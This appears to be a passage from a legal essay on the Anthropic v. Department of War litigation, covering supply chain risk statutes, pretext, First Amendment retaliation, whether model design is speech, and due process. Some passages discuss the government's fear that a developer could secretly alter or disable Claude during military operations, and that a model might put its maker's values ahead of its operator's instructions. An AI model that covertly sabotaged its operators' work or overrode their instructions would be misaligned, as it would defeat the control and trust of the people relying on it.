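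The Department also broke its own regulations, which require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while also negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for AI supply chain risks, but the Department had not changed the regulation. The requirement is useful because a negotiator who has just failed to get a contract term is not the best person to judge whether the other side is dangerous.

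The Department called these errors harmless. Lin answered that a court can excuse an error only if it clearly made no difference, and that Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

Government lawyer Sharon Swingle told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon chose the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that Congress requires agencies to consider milder options first, such as not buying the model. The D.C. Circuit recited the requirement and rejected Anthropic's claims that the exclusion was arbitrary and unauthorized. The court had more to review than Lin did, because Hegseth had by then considered and refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the Section 4713 designation. That may partly explain the different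 outcomes, although a reason given in June is weak evidence that anyone weighed alternatives in March.

The Department had plenty of ordinary tools. Federal contracts normally let the government end them for its own convenience. The Department could also let a contract expire, or make the "any lawful use" term a condition of bidding, so that a company with usage restrictions would not qualify.

The Department's best answer was that if a defense contractor builds Claude into a targeting system, the Department has no direct contract with Anthropic to cancel. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem, and she cited a procurement rule that generally bars contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to suppliers the government has debarred. But that rule applies only after the government has started or completed separate proceedings against the supplier,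 and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the standard version of Claude.

A contract clause would have been a better solution. The Department can require a contractor to use only models without usage restrictions, or to get approval for any model it builds into a weapon. It was already writing such clauses to enforce its ban on Anthropic. Changing existing contracts takes negotiation and sometimes money, so a designation would have been faster. The Department could have made that argument in writing when it made the designation.

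### How far should judges defer?

Officials know far more than judges about how the military uses software and what happens when it fails. Wrongly upholding a company's exclusion may also do less harm than wrongly lifting it, since the company loses revenue while a bad model could get soldiers killed. The D.C. Circuit panel reasoned similarly in April when it refused to suspend the designation during an active conflict. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg. Their September opinion treated weighing a new technology's risks as part of the secretary's job and found that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority," as quoted in a summary of the case.

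A supply chain designation is also a prediction, and the government can't always wait for proof, because an operation might fail first. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, government lawyer Eric Hamilton explained the fear that Anthropic would go from raising concerns to manipulating its software so that it no longer worked as the Department expected.

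The Supreme Court accepted a prediction of this kind in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. A federal statute made that a crime because the United States lists the party as a terrorist organization. The government argued that even peaceful help could free up resources for violence and make the party look more legitimate. The Court agreed, six to three, writing that in this field "conclusions must often be based on informed judgment rather than concrete evidence."

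The Department can fairly rely on that sentence, but it had less support for its prediction than the government did in *Humanitarian Law Project* in 2010. Congress had found that the terrorist organizations in that case were so tainted by crime that any contribution helped their violence, and the State Department backed that finding with evidence. The Court also stressed that the law left people free to praise the organizations independently. In Anthropic's case, Congress had made no finding about the company or its industry, and the prediction came from an official in the middle of a dispute with the company. The Court in *Humanitarian Law Project* also warned against "abdication of the judicial role," in the passage Lin quoted.

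Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency's interpretation, so judges decide whether "manipulate" covers open restrictions. The Department still deserves some deference on its prediction about whether Anthropic is likely to do something that word covers.

This makes the choice of definition more important. Under Lin's reading of Section 3252, or Henderson's of Section 4713, the Department has to predict secret sabotage, and a court has to ask whether it had any basis for that prediction. Lin wrote that even "maximum deference" could not save the designation, because there was nothing to defer to. Under the majority's reading, the central fact is that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which Anthropic admits. The Department then needs deference mainly on how serious the problem is and whether a milder measure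 would solve it, and the government can win on those questions much more easily.

### Was national security the real reason?

Courts are less willing to defer to the government when they suspect that its official reason is a pretext. The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the 2020 census should ask whether people were citizens because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court found that his explanation did not match the evidence and sent the decision back to him.

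Lin saw a similar mismatch. Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation before Michael finished the memorandum meant to justify it, and almost every other supporting document was dated March 2 or 3 or prepared for the lawsuit. The exception was a vendor's report from February 26, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence of the claimed risks in it.

The Department replied that an official may have a preference before the paperwork is done. It cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court upheld the end of an immigration policy that the administration had long wanted to drop. Lin distinguished that case because the agency there had spent six weeks reconsidering. The Department's lawyers also wrote in their brief that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action," which suggested that he was not open to changing his mind.

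Lin also found that the government's reasons had changed. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of new versions. MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic made a similar complaint in its final brief, claiming the Department had "abandoned" part of its argument.

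Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. An agency that learns it was wrong about the technology should drop the claim, and the worry about new versions was already in Michael's original memorandum. In the census case, the Supreme Court also accepted that officials can have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones. Still, if the Department seriously feared a shutdown during combat, it is odd that the fear lasted only a week after Michael swore to it, and odder that he was trying to close a deal with the same company on March 4.

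Whether the designation was pretextual depends partly on the statute. In a February 27 post, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Claude for every lawful purpose. Under the majority's reading, refusing such access can make a company a supply chain risk if the refusal is built into the product, so the Department would have had no need to hide its reason. If the law instead requires a danger of sabotage, the sabotage theory looks like something officials added afterward to turn a contract dispute into a security threat. Hegseth also accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" in the same post, which is harder to explain as a technical assessment under either reading.

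Lin threw out the designation instead of sending it back for a better explanation, partly because her preliminary injunction had blocked it for more than five months and the government had shown no resulting harm. The lack of demonstrated harm is weaker evidence than it seems, because the separate Section 4713 designation kept Claude out of the Department's contracts for most of that time. The Department could hardly have shown what would happen without any exclusion.

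### Other suppliers with usage restrictions

Many software licenses forbid certain uses, and under the majority's rule the legal risk depends on whether the product itself enforces the restriction. If a mapping company's license bans the use of its maps for targeting missiles, but the maps work the same for everyone, the company has arguably manipulated nothing. By contrast, an American drone maker whose drones will not take off near airports has designed its product to deny a use that the Army might need. The restriction is public and protects airliners, but on the majority's reading neither fact exempts it from the definition.

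AI developers are unusually exposed to this label because they can train a model to behave as a contract term requires. Henderson warned that a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Department thinks unreasonable now poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article."

Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that this power extends to "all contractors, absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive," according to Bot Mutiny. It also points out that officials besides the secretary of war would have this power. The head of a civilian agency could use Section 4713 against a supplier whose software refused the agency's requests, if the agency could connect the problem to national security. The exclusion would cover only that agency's procurement, so the supplier could keep its other customers.

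Before the ruling, TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), which CCIA joined, argued that the government may not use pretextual security findings to win disagreements over commercial contract terms. It also warned that bypassing established procedures destabilizes government contracting. These groups represent companies that sell software to the government and have a financial interest in keeping control of their terms, though that does not make the argument wrong. A small supplier with one large federal customer has more to fear from such a finding than Anthropic, which could afford two lawsuits.

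A supplier can also lose much more business than its designation legally covers, because contractors may go further than the law requires. In April, MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. Keeping the two apart takes effort, since the same engineer may work on a fighter jet and a civilian airliner on the same day. After the September ruling, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

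Defenders of the government think a supplier should accept that risk or stay out of military work. Thayer agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that no company should benefit from being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote in April that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the Department, "not a tech company."

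The argument that usage restrictions give a supplier a veto is strongest when the supplier is hard to replace. A restriction is a weak veto if the Department can buy another model next week, but it comes close to a real one if removing the old model takes six months, the period Hegseth allowed. That is a good reason for the military to insist on its terms before it depends on a product, but a weaker reason for officially finding that the supplier endangers national security, particularly when the Department used Claude for many months under stricter terms and gave the company a Top Secret clearance.

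A developer that accepts the Department's terms can still fall within the majority's definition. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, which could be described as manipulating a product to deny some of its uses. The Department has not decided that their restrictions are a problem, which protects them for now.

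## Does the First Amendment protect a developer that refuses the government's terms?

An agency may drop a contractor for many reasons, but not to punish it for protected speech, so Anthropic could win on First Amendment grounds even if Section 4713 is as broad as the D.C. Circuit majority thinks. The difficulty is deciding which parts of Anthropic's conduct count as speech. The company criticized the government in public, turned down a contract term, and trained Claude to refuse certain requests. Lawyers on both sides have sometimes failed to distinguish these actions, although the law protects them very differently.

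### Criticism and refusal

The First Amendment clearly protects a developer's public criticism. Amodei's January essay, his *New York Times* interview and his February 26 statement all concerned how a democracy should use AI in war and surveillance, and speech about public affairs gets the strongest protection.

Refusing a contract term is mostly conduct rather than speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools wanted to restrict military recruiters on campus to protest the ban on openly gay service members, but a federal statute would cut their universities' funding if they did. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute. It reasoned that the statute regulated what the schools did and left them free to say whatever they liked about the policy. It also reasoned that someone who sees a recruiter working off campus can't tell that the school is protesting unless the school explains.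 By the same logic, a developer that won't license its model for autonomous weapons expresses nothing until it gives its reasons.

Developers nearly always give their reasons for refusing. Judge Lin counted Anthropic's private explanations to the Department as protected speech along with its public ones, because the company was stating its red lines and the "practical and moral reasons" for them. This approach could go too far, because if merely telling a buyer no were protected, any failed negotiation over a public issue could become a constitutional case. It makes more sense to protect only the developer's reasons for refusing.

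### The retaliation test

Lin applied the Ninth Circuit's test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

On the first element, the government argued that speech connected with contract negotiations is not protected at all. Lin cited two Supreme Court decisions against this. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), an Illinois state employee objected to paying union fees. The Court ruled for him partly because a union that bargains with a state over pay and benefits is speaking about matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator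 had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. The regulator replied that she had addressed only business practices, but the Court unanimously let the suit proceed. Hegseth's ban similarly required contractors to cut off a speaker.

The government did not contest the second element. The test concerns a hypothetical speaker, so it didn't matter that Anthropic kept speaking. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI wrote that the measures chilled professional debate about the risks of frontier systems.

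Motive was harder to prove, though officials had put a good deal in writing. The president called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY," and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric." Michael complained in his memorandum that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Department. The president and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin read this as a complaint about public pressure, because the private talks had been polite. Her reading is plausible, but the president also wrote in his post that Anthropic wanted the Department to obey its terms of service, which sounds more like a complaint about the contract.

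The final step comes from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). A school board declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a staff dress code and also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court let the board try to prove that it would have dropped him even if he had not contacted the station, because the Court did not want speaking out to leave a teacher better off than he would otherwise have been.

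The Department's lawyers made a similar argument, writing that it "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused the term without saying anything in public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this for several reasons. By the summer, the Department said it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, which Lin took as a concession that accepting the term would not have protected the company. The Department had also praised Anthropic and given it a security clearance during the two years the restrictions had been in force. The record did not mention a supply chain risk until after newspapers had reported the dispute. The government pointed to an earlier email in which Michael mentioned trust, but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Department.

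The supposed concession proves less than Lin thought. Hegseth told Anthropic in his ultimatum that it could avoid designation by accepting all lawful uses, whatever theory his lawyers adopted months later. The two years of good relations also have an innocent explanation, because the Department had only recently decided that it wanted AI without usage restrictions. The late appearance of any security concern is better evidence for Anthropic than either of these points.

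### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the first two elements but could "discern no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, concluding that the "nub of this dispute was contractual." Its argument, which Reason reproduces, rests mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet in 2024 and 2025 the Department took no action against it and gave it more work. Negotiations continued after Amodei's January essay, and the Department acted only when they broke down over the contract term. The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, noting that he demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose in the same post.

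This chronology shows that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the Department. It is much less useful for the February 26 statement, in which Amodei both rejected the term and told the public why. Because the refusal and the criticism came together, the order of events cannot show which caused the response a day later.

The ultimatum is better evidence for the government. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic two days before that statement, and he demanded only that the company accept the contract term, not that it keep quiet. Anthropic's best evidence is the breadth of the government's response. Its refusal of a military contract term does not explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic should be forbidden.

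Michael's memorandum also helps Anthropic, because it gives the company's behavior in the press as a reason to distrust it. In the passage that Reason reproduces, the majority discusses Hegseth's post but not this part of the memorandum. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the majority overlooked the Department's own words, and it cites Lin's finding of "direct evidence" that speech motivated the parallel designation.

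Officials were probably angry about both the refusal and the criticism. If so, the result depends heavily on which side must prove what role the speech played. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted even without the speech, while the majority required Anthropic to prove that the speech caused the exclusion. The majority found no connection between the two, so it did not need to consider how mixed motives would affect the result.

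*Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, partly attributed the courts' different preliminary rulings in the spring to the two statutes. The courts also had different measures before them, since only Lin was reviewing the president's order and the ban on contractors. A contract dispute more plausibly explains a restriction on military procurement than a ban across the whole government.

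But this cannot fully reconcile the rulings. Lin also found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day as the other and for largely the same reasons. He is unlikely to have been punishing speech under one statute and not the other. The government has a respectable argument that it would have made these two designations anyway, but its argument is very weak for the president's order. Lin remarked at the July 30 hearing that the record seemed to contain nothing from before the order about whether Anthropic posed a threat, according to Parloff's live account, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government's lawyer, James Harlow, suggested judging the order on the face of the president's post.

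### Do contractors have less freedom of speech?

The government also relied on the *Pickering* test, under which it may sometimes punish its employees for speech it could not punish in anyone else. The test comes from the case of Marvin Pickering, an Illinois teacher whose school board fired him for writing to a newspaper to criticize how it had raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for Pickering but recognized that a public employer may sometimes need to restrict its employees' speech to keep its services running.

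*Umbehr* extended the test to contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its governing board, which ended his contract. The Court held that he deserved the same kind of protection as an employee, but noted that both sides' interests are usually somewhat weaker when the speaker is a contractor. It did not decide what protection a company has when bidding for government work for the first time. An AI developer that publicly rejects the "any lawful use" term before ever selling to the Department would be in that position.

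Lin held that the *Pickering* balance did not apply to Anthropic because the government had used its power as a sovereign, not as a customer. A customer can end a contract or decline to award one. The president and Hegseth had publicly and permanently barred Anthropic from federal work and threatened its other business relationships, apparently as a warning to other AI companies and contractors. Harlow objected that "sovereign" is imprecise, since everything a government does is sovereign, and said the issue was whether the government was regulating. But according to Parloff, when Lin asked about a drone maker that the government drops while putting up a billboard warning others not to deal with it, Harlow agreed that this was moving toward regulation.

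She reached the same result under *Pickering*. Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of frontier AI, which is a matter of public concern and not just the details of one contract. The government's concerns were a hypothetical risk of sabotage and a loss of trust, and its measures went much further than either could justify. Its continued dealings with Anthropic also suggested that it did not take the risk very seriously.

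The government's best precedent was *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision about an executive order that unions had challenged as retaliation. Talking points issued with the order contained hostile remarks, but the court found that the president would have issued the order without the hostility. Lin distinguished the case because the measures against Anthropic themselves contained retaliatory language. This is clearly true of the two social media posts but less true of the formal Section 3252 notice, which was written in dry statutory language. The complaints about the press appeared in Michael's memorandum instead.

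Lin's *Pickering* analysis is also weaker if a court considers each measure separately, as Harlow urged at the hearing. Lin considered them together and wrote that the government had conceded she should. The Section 3252 designation applied only to national security systems and, viewed alone, looks much more like a purchasing decision. A court would then give the government's interest more weight, although the government would still need some evidence that the risk was real.

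### Is a model's design speech?

Five groups that support Anthropic, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, argue in *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) that the First Amendment also protects the design of Claude. Anthropic's staff choose the training data, write the principles Claude learns to follow, and decide what it must never produce, such as child exploitation material. According to the brief, these choices express the company's values, so the government cannot demand a model without safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print.

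The brief relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for fuller analysis. But the majority explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a mix of views it prefers.

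*Moody* does not settle the question for AI developers. The majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the answer might be different if a company let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Claude's output is even further removed from human editing, because Anthropic's staff write general principles and the model then produces sentences that none of them has seen.

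That distance is the basis of Salib's argument that AI outputs are not protected speech. Tim Wu's *Machine Speech* (2013) argues on different grounds that courts should be reluctant to protect software that mainly performs a task for its user rather than communicating its maker's ideas. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. Earlier decisions protecting source code do not settle whether AI output is speech, because programmers write and read source code themselves.

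One of the brief's examples suggests that the design argument has limits. In this hypothetical, the Department uses Claude to study intelligence, choose targets, match them to weapons and launch the missiles. A safeguard that prevents the launch stops an act, and is hardly more expressive than the safety catch on a rifle. The brief also describes a safeguard that stops officials from searching social media for criticism of the government and identifying anonymous authors. That safeguard is much more closely connected to free speech, but the speech most obviously at risk belongs to the people posting, not to Anthropic.

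The argument also fits the facts poorly. The two disputed restrictions were only contract terms, so Anthropic could have dropped them without retraining Claude. Harlow told Lin that the Department had never asked for a special model. FIRE et al. still treat the demand as an attempt to change what Claude says and refuses. The compelled-speech claim would be much stronger if the Department had ordered Anthropic to train certain refusals out of the model.

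A developer that claims its model as its own expression can also hurt other parts of its case. The brief quotes Jared Kaplan on the values Anthropic teaches Claude, and the D.C. Circuit quoted the same testimony when it described how the company controls its model. The more firmly a developer says its model expresses the company's values, the more easily a customer can worry that the model will put those values ahead of the customer's instructions.

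Neither court decided whether model design is speech. Judge Lin found enough protected speech in Anthropic's statements, so she did not decide its claims that the government had discriminated against it based on the subject or viewpoint of its speech, or had punished it for petitioning officials. The D.C. Circuit majority ruled only on Anthropic's advocacy, and Judge Henderson did not address the First Amendment because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

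Even if courts fully accepted the design argument, the government could usually buy a different model. Books are speech, but an army does not censor an author by buying someone else's field manual. The argument would be more useful against regulation, such as a law dictating what every public chatbot says about a war.

### Is the contract term an unconstitutional condition?

The government does not have to buy Claude, but under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions it may not deny even an optional benefit on a basis that infringes free speech. FIRE et al. argue in a footnote that ending Anthropic's contract raises serious concerns under this doctrine.

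In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a program that paid private groups to fight HIV/AIDS abroad. Congress required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected because taking a public position could make it harder to work with prostitutes, who were at high risk of infection. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. It held that the government may set conditions that define what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control speech outside the program. Congress could therefore forbid groups to spend their grants promoting prostitution, but it could not make them adopt the government's belief, because a group cannot profess that belief when spending federal money and deny it the rest of the time.

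The "any lawful use" term looks constitutional under this test. It governs what the Department may do with a model it pays for and does not affect the developer's other customers. It does not require anyone to endorse autonomous weapons. Amodei could have signed the contract and still publicly urged Congress to ban them. He might have felt complicit in how the military used Claude, but the law schools in *FAIR* also objected to helping the military, and the Court did not treat that help as an endorsement.

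A broader term could be unconstitutional. If a clause required Anthropic to drop its restrictions for ordinary consumers, the Department could not justify it solely by what it needs from its own copy of Claude. A ban on criticizing military uses of AI would be even harder to justify. But the Court acknowledged in *Alliance for Open Society* that the line between conditions that define a program and conditions that reach outside it is "hardly clear," because the government can describe a program broadly enough to include almost any condition. The Department might say that it is buying a trusted partnership as well as software, and that a trusted partner does not criticize it in the press. If courts accepted that description, the doctrine would protect very little speech.

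A developer can challenge the penalties for refusing a term more easily than the term itself. A seller that rejects a buyer's terms loses the sale, but it does not normally lose business with the buyer's other suppliers. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic warns that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But a developer that refuses without criticizing the government will get little help from the First Amendment as courts now apply it. It would have to rely mainly on due process and on the limits in the procurement statutes.

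### Can criticism show that an AI company is untrustworthy?

None of these free speech tests depends on what a company makes, but the government argued that the nature of AI affects what it may consider as evidence. Harlow told Lin that the Army can take a rifle apart and check it against its specifications, but can't do the same with a frontier model. He argued that the Department therefore has to trust the developer and may treat the company's speech as evidence of its intentions.

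Courts generally allow the government to use a speaker's words as evidence of intent. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove his motive. If Amodei had written that Anthropic would secretly weaken Claude during a war it opposed, the Department could have acted on that statement, and a retaliation claim should fail. This use of speech as evidence is the best free speech argument for treating the developers of opaque models differently.

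But Amodei only gave his opinions on surveillance law and Claude's reliability. Lin asked Harlow what would happen if the government ended the contracts of every defense contractor that had criticized the president, on the ground that it could no longer trust them. Harlow said the *Pickering* balance would apply and the result would depend on the facts. A test under which the legality of such a purge depends on the facts gives contractors very little protection.

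Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that opacity and privileged access, which all frontier developers share, do not make First Amendment safeguards radically different. He also argued that supplying frontier AI is nothing like an employee's work and so falls outside *Pickering*. That argument is not specific to AI, since building submarines is also nothing like an ordinary government job.

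Treating criticism as a sign of disloyalty would also give the military less information about its suppliers and the models it buys. Anthropic publishes a long account of the values it wants Claude to have, which gives officials much to object to. A competitor that publishes nothing may train its model to refuse just as many requests. If a developer can lose government business by speaking openly, the sensible commercial choice is to say less.

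## What notice and hearing is a developer owed before it is excluded?

A developer that can't prove retaliation may still have a due process claim, because that claim doesn't depend on why officials acted. The developer has to show that the government took away a constitutionally protected interest without giving it a fair chance to respond. In national security cases, the developer usually gets a letter, the unclassified evidence, and some time to reply in writing. The process rarely involves a courtroom or witnesses.

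### Reputation and the right to compete

No company has a right to win a government contract, so losing a bid does not by itself entitle a developer to notice and a hearing. Neither does damage to its reputation. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville had given shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man who had not been convicted. The Supreme Court held that harm to his reputation alone did not give him a due process claim. It had ruled the other way in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), where a police chief posted notices in liquor stores that named a woman and barred the stores from selling to her for a year. She had lost a legal right as well as her reputation, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus."

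The D.C. Circuit accepts two versions of the "plus." Either the government formally excludes a company from some category of future contracts, or the stigma is so severe that it largely shuts the company out of its trade. Two Chinese companies tested these theories in August 2026, after the Pentagon put them on its list of "Chinese military companies." Companies on the list cannot contract with the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security.

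The drone maker DJI relied only on the second theory and lost this part of its case on August 14. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) noted that DJI still led the drone market after years on the list, although some large customers had left. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, relied on the first theory and won four days later. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that Hesai didn't have to name a contract it wanted, because it had lost the right to compete for contracts open to everyone else.

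Anthropic would probably have lost on DJI's theory. The government pointed to news reports of the company's growing revenue in April and June, but Judge Lin discounted them because her injunction was protecting the company by then. She relied instead on Hesai's theory, under which revenue matters much less. Anthropic had lost the right to be considered for federal work, and the government had officially labeled it an "adversary."

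The Section 4713 designation has a milder legal meaning, since the statute covers "any person" and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble." But a customer who hears that the Pentagon considers a company a national security risk is unlikely to know this. Although the exclusion is also narrower than the president's order, a bar on one category of contracts is enough for a due process claim.

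### What security agencies have had to disclose

The modern rule comes from *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The State Department had designated two Iranian resistance groups together as a foreign terrorist organization, a label that makes it a crime to give them money. The statute did not require advance notice, but the D.C. Circuit held that the Constitution did. Before making a designation final, the secretary of state had to notify the groups, show them the unclassified material supporting it, and let them respond in writing. The secretary could keep classified evidence secret, but could delay the notice only by showing a specific need.

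One of the groups, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, later asked the department to remove it from the list and submitted evidence, but the department refused. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the group because it had not seen the unclassified material the department was collecting until the decision was final. Its chance to submit evidence was much less useful because it had to guess what it needed to rebut.

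*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) applied the same rule to a business deal. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind farm companies in Oregon, near a Navy training area. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies. Ralls had presented its case to the committee without seeing the evidence against it. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the president acted.

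The Ninth Circuit's *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012) is more favorable to the government on timing. The Treasury froze the assets of an Oregon charity it suspected of supporting terrorism. As with other asset freezes, it didn't have to warn the charity first. But the court held that the Treasury violated due process by then failing to give the charity most of its reasons. The court also held that the Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness of using secret evidence, for example by preparing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity still lost its due process claim because the court found the errors harmless.

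In Hesai's case, the Pentagon argued that a company with advance notice could hide its ties to the Chinese government by spinning off parts of its business. Garcia answered that the Pentagon had not explained how a publicly traded company would do this, particularly one that was already on the list and knew of the Pentagon's interest. He contrasted this with a 1974 Supreme Court case about a yacht, which the owner could have sailed away if the government had given notice of the seizure.

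Winning such a case may not get a company off the list. In both Iranian cases and in *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit left the designation in place while the agency supplied the missing procedure. Lin threw out Anthropic's Section 3252 designation partly because she had also found that it violated the statute.

### The *Mathews* test applied to Anthropic

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the government stopped George Eldridge's Social Security disability payments without first giving him the oral hearing he wanted. The Supreme Court weighed three factors: the private interest, the risk of error and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest. Eldridge lost because the decision to stop payments rested mostly on written medical reports, and he could get a full hearing and back payments later. Officials had also written to him before stopping the payments, given their reasons and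 invited him to respond, so the case is weaker support than people often assume for the idea that a later hearing is enough. Before its exclusion, Anthropic got less than Eldridge had before his payments stopped.

On the first factor, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had a strong interest in its reputation and its eligibility for all federal work. On the second, she found a serious risk of error, because Michael's memorandum rested mainly on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, which the company could easily have corrected. She found that Anthropic knew the Department disliked its contract terms but learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. On the third factor, Lin accepted that national security can weigh very heavily but found nothing urgent about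 this case. The government therefore had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. It had offered 30 days to appeal the Section 3252 designation afterward, but it provided no agency procedure at any stage for challenging the president's order or Hegseth's ban on contractors.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the need to move quickly allowed the Department to hear from Anthropic after excluding it. Under the *Mathews* factors, this weights the government's interest most heavily. The private interest was also smaller than in the California case, where the government-wide ban was at stake too.

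The majority's broad definition of a supply chain risk also makes a hearing seem less useful. If the Department may exclude a company because its model refuses some requests, and the company admits that it does, proving that there is no kill switch won't change the result. The Supreme Court used similar logic in *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003). It held that a man on a public sex offender registry wasn't entitled to a hearing to show that he was no longer dangerous, because the law listed people based on their convictions alone.

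But Section 4713 also requires officials to judge whether exclusion is necessary and whether a milder measure would work. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school district fired a security guard for failing to disclose a felony conviction. The Supreme Court held that he should have had a chance to respond first, partly because dismissal may be the wrong response even when the facts are clear. Officials are also easier to persuade before they act. By this reasoning, Anthropic should have had a chance to propose something short of exclusion, even if every fact about Claude was beyond dispute.

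### Was speed necessary?

Section 4713 ordinarily requires an agency to tell a supplier that it is considering exclusion, explain as much of the basis as security allows, and wait up to 30 days for a response. The agency may delay this notice for urgent national security interests, but only temporarily and to the extent necessary. Few courts have had reason to interpret this exception. In April the D.C. Circuit panel called the meaning of an urgent interest a novel and difficult question, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

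The Department had some reason to hurry. The United States was in an active military conflict, and while the Department waited for a response, contractors could have kept building Claude into new systems, making it harder to remove. Bot Mutiny quotes a passage in which the majority said Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of the model.

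That is a good reason to stop signing new contracts that involve Claude, but a weaker reason to deny Anthropic a few weeks to respond. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products. If it could safely run Claude until late summer, it could probably have waited until early April for a letter in response. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic objects that the Department invoked urgency "in a single conclusory sentence" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026).

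Ordinary contracting practice gives the government a better argument. When an agency suspects a contractor of fraud, it can suspend the company from new contracts at once and hear its side afterward. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit suggested that the government could do this for about a month without a hearing. Anthropic received the Department's supporting materials on March 19, about two weeks after the first notice, which is fairly prompt by that standard. But a suspension lasts only while the government investigates, and Hegseth had already called his decision final on February 27.

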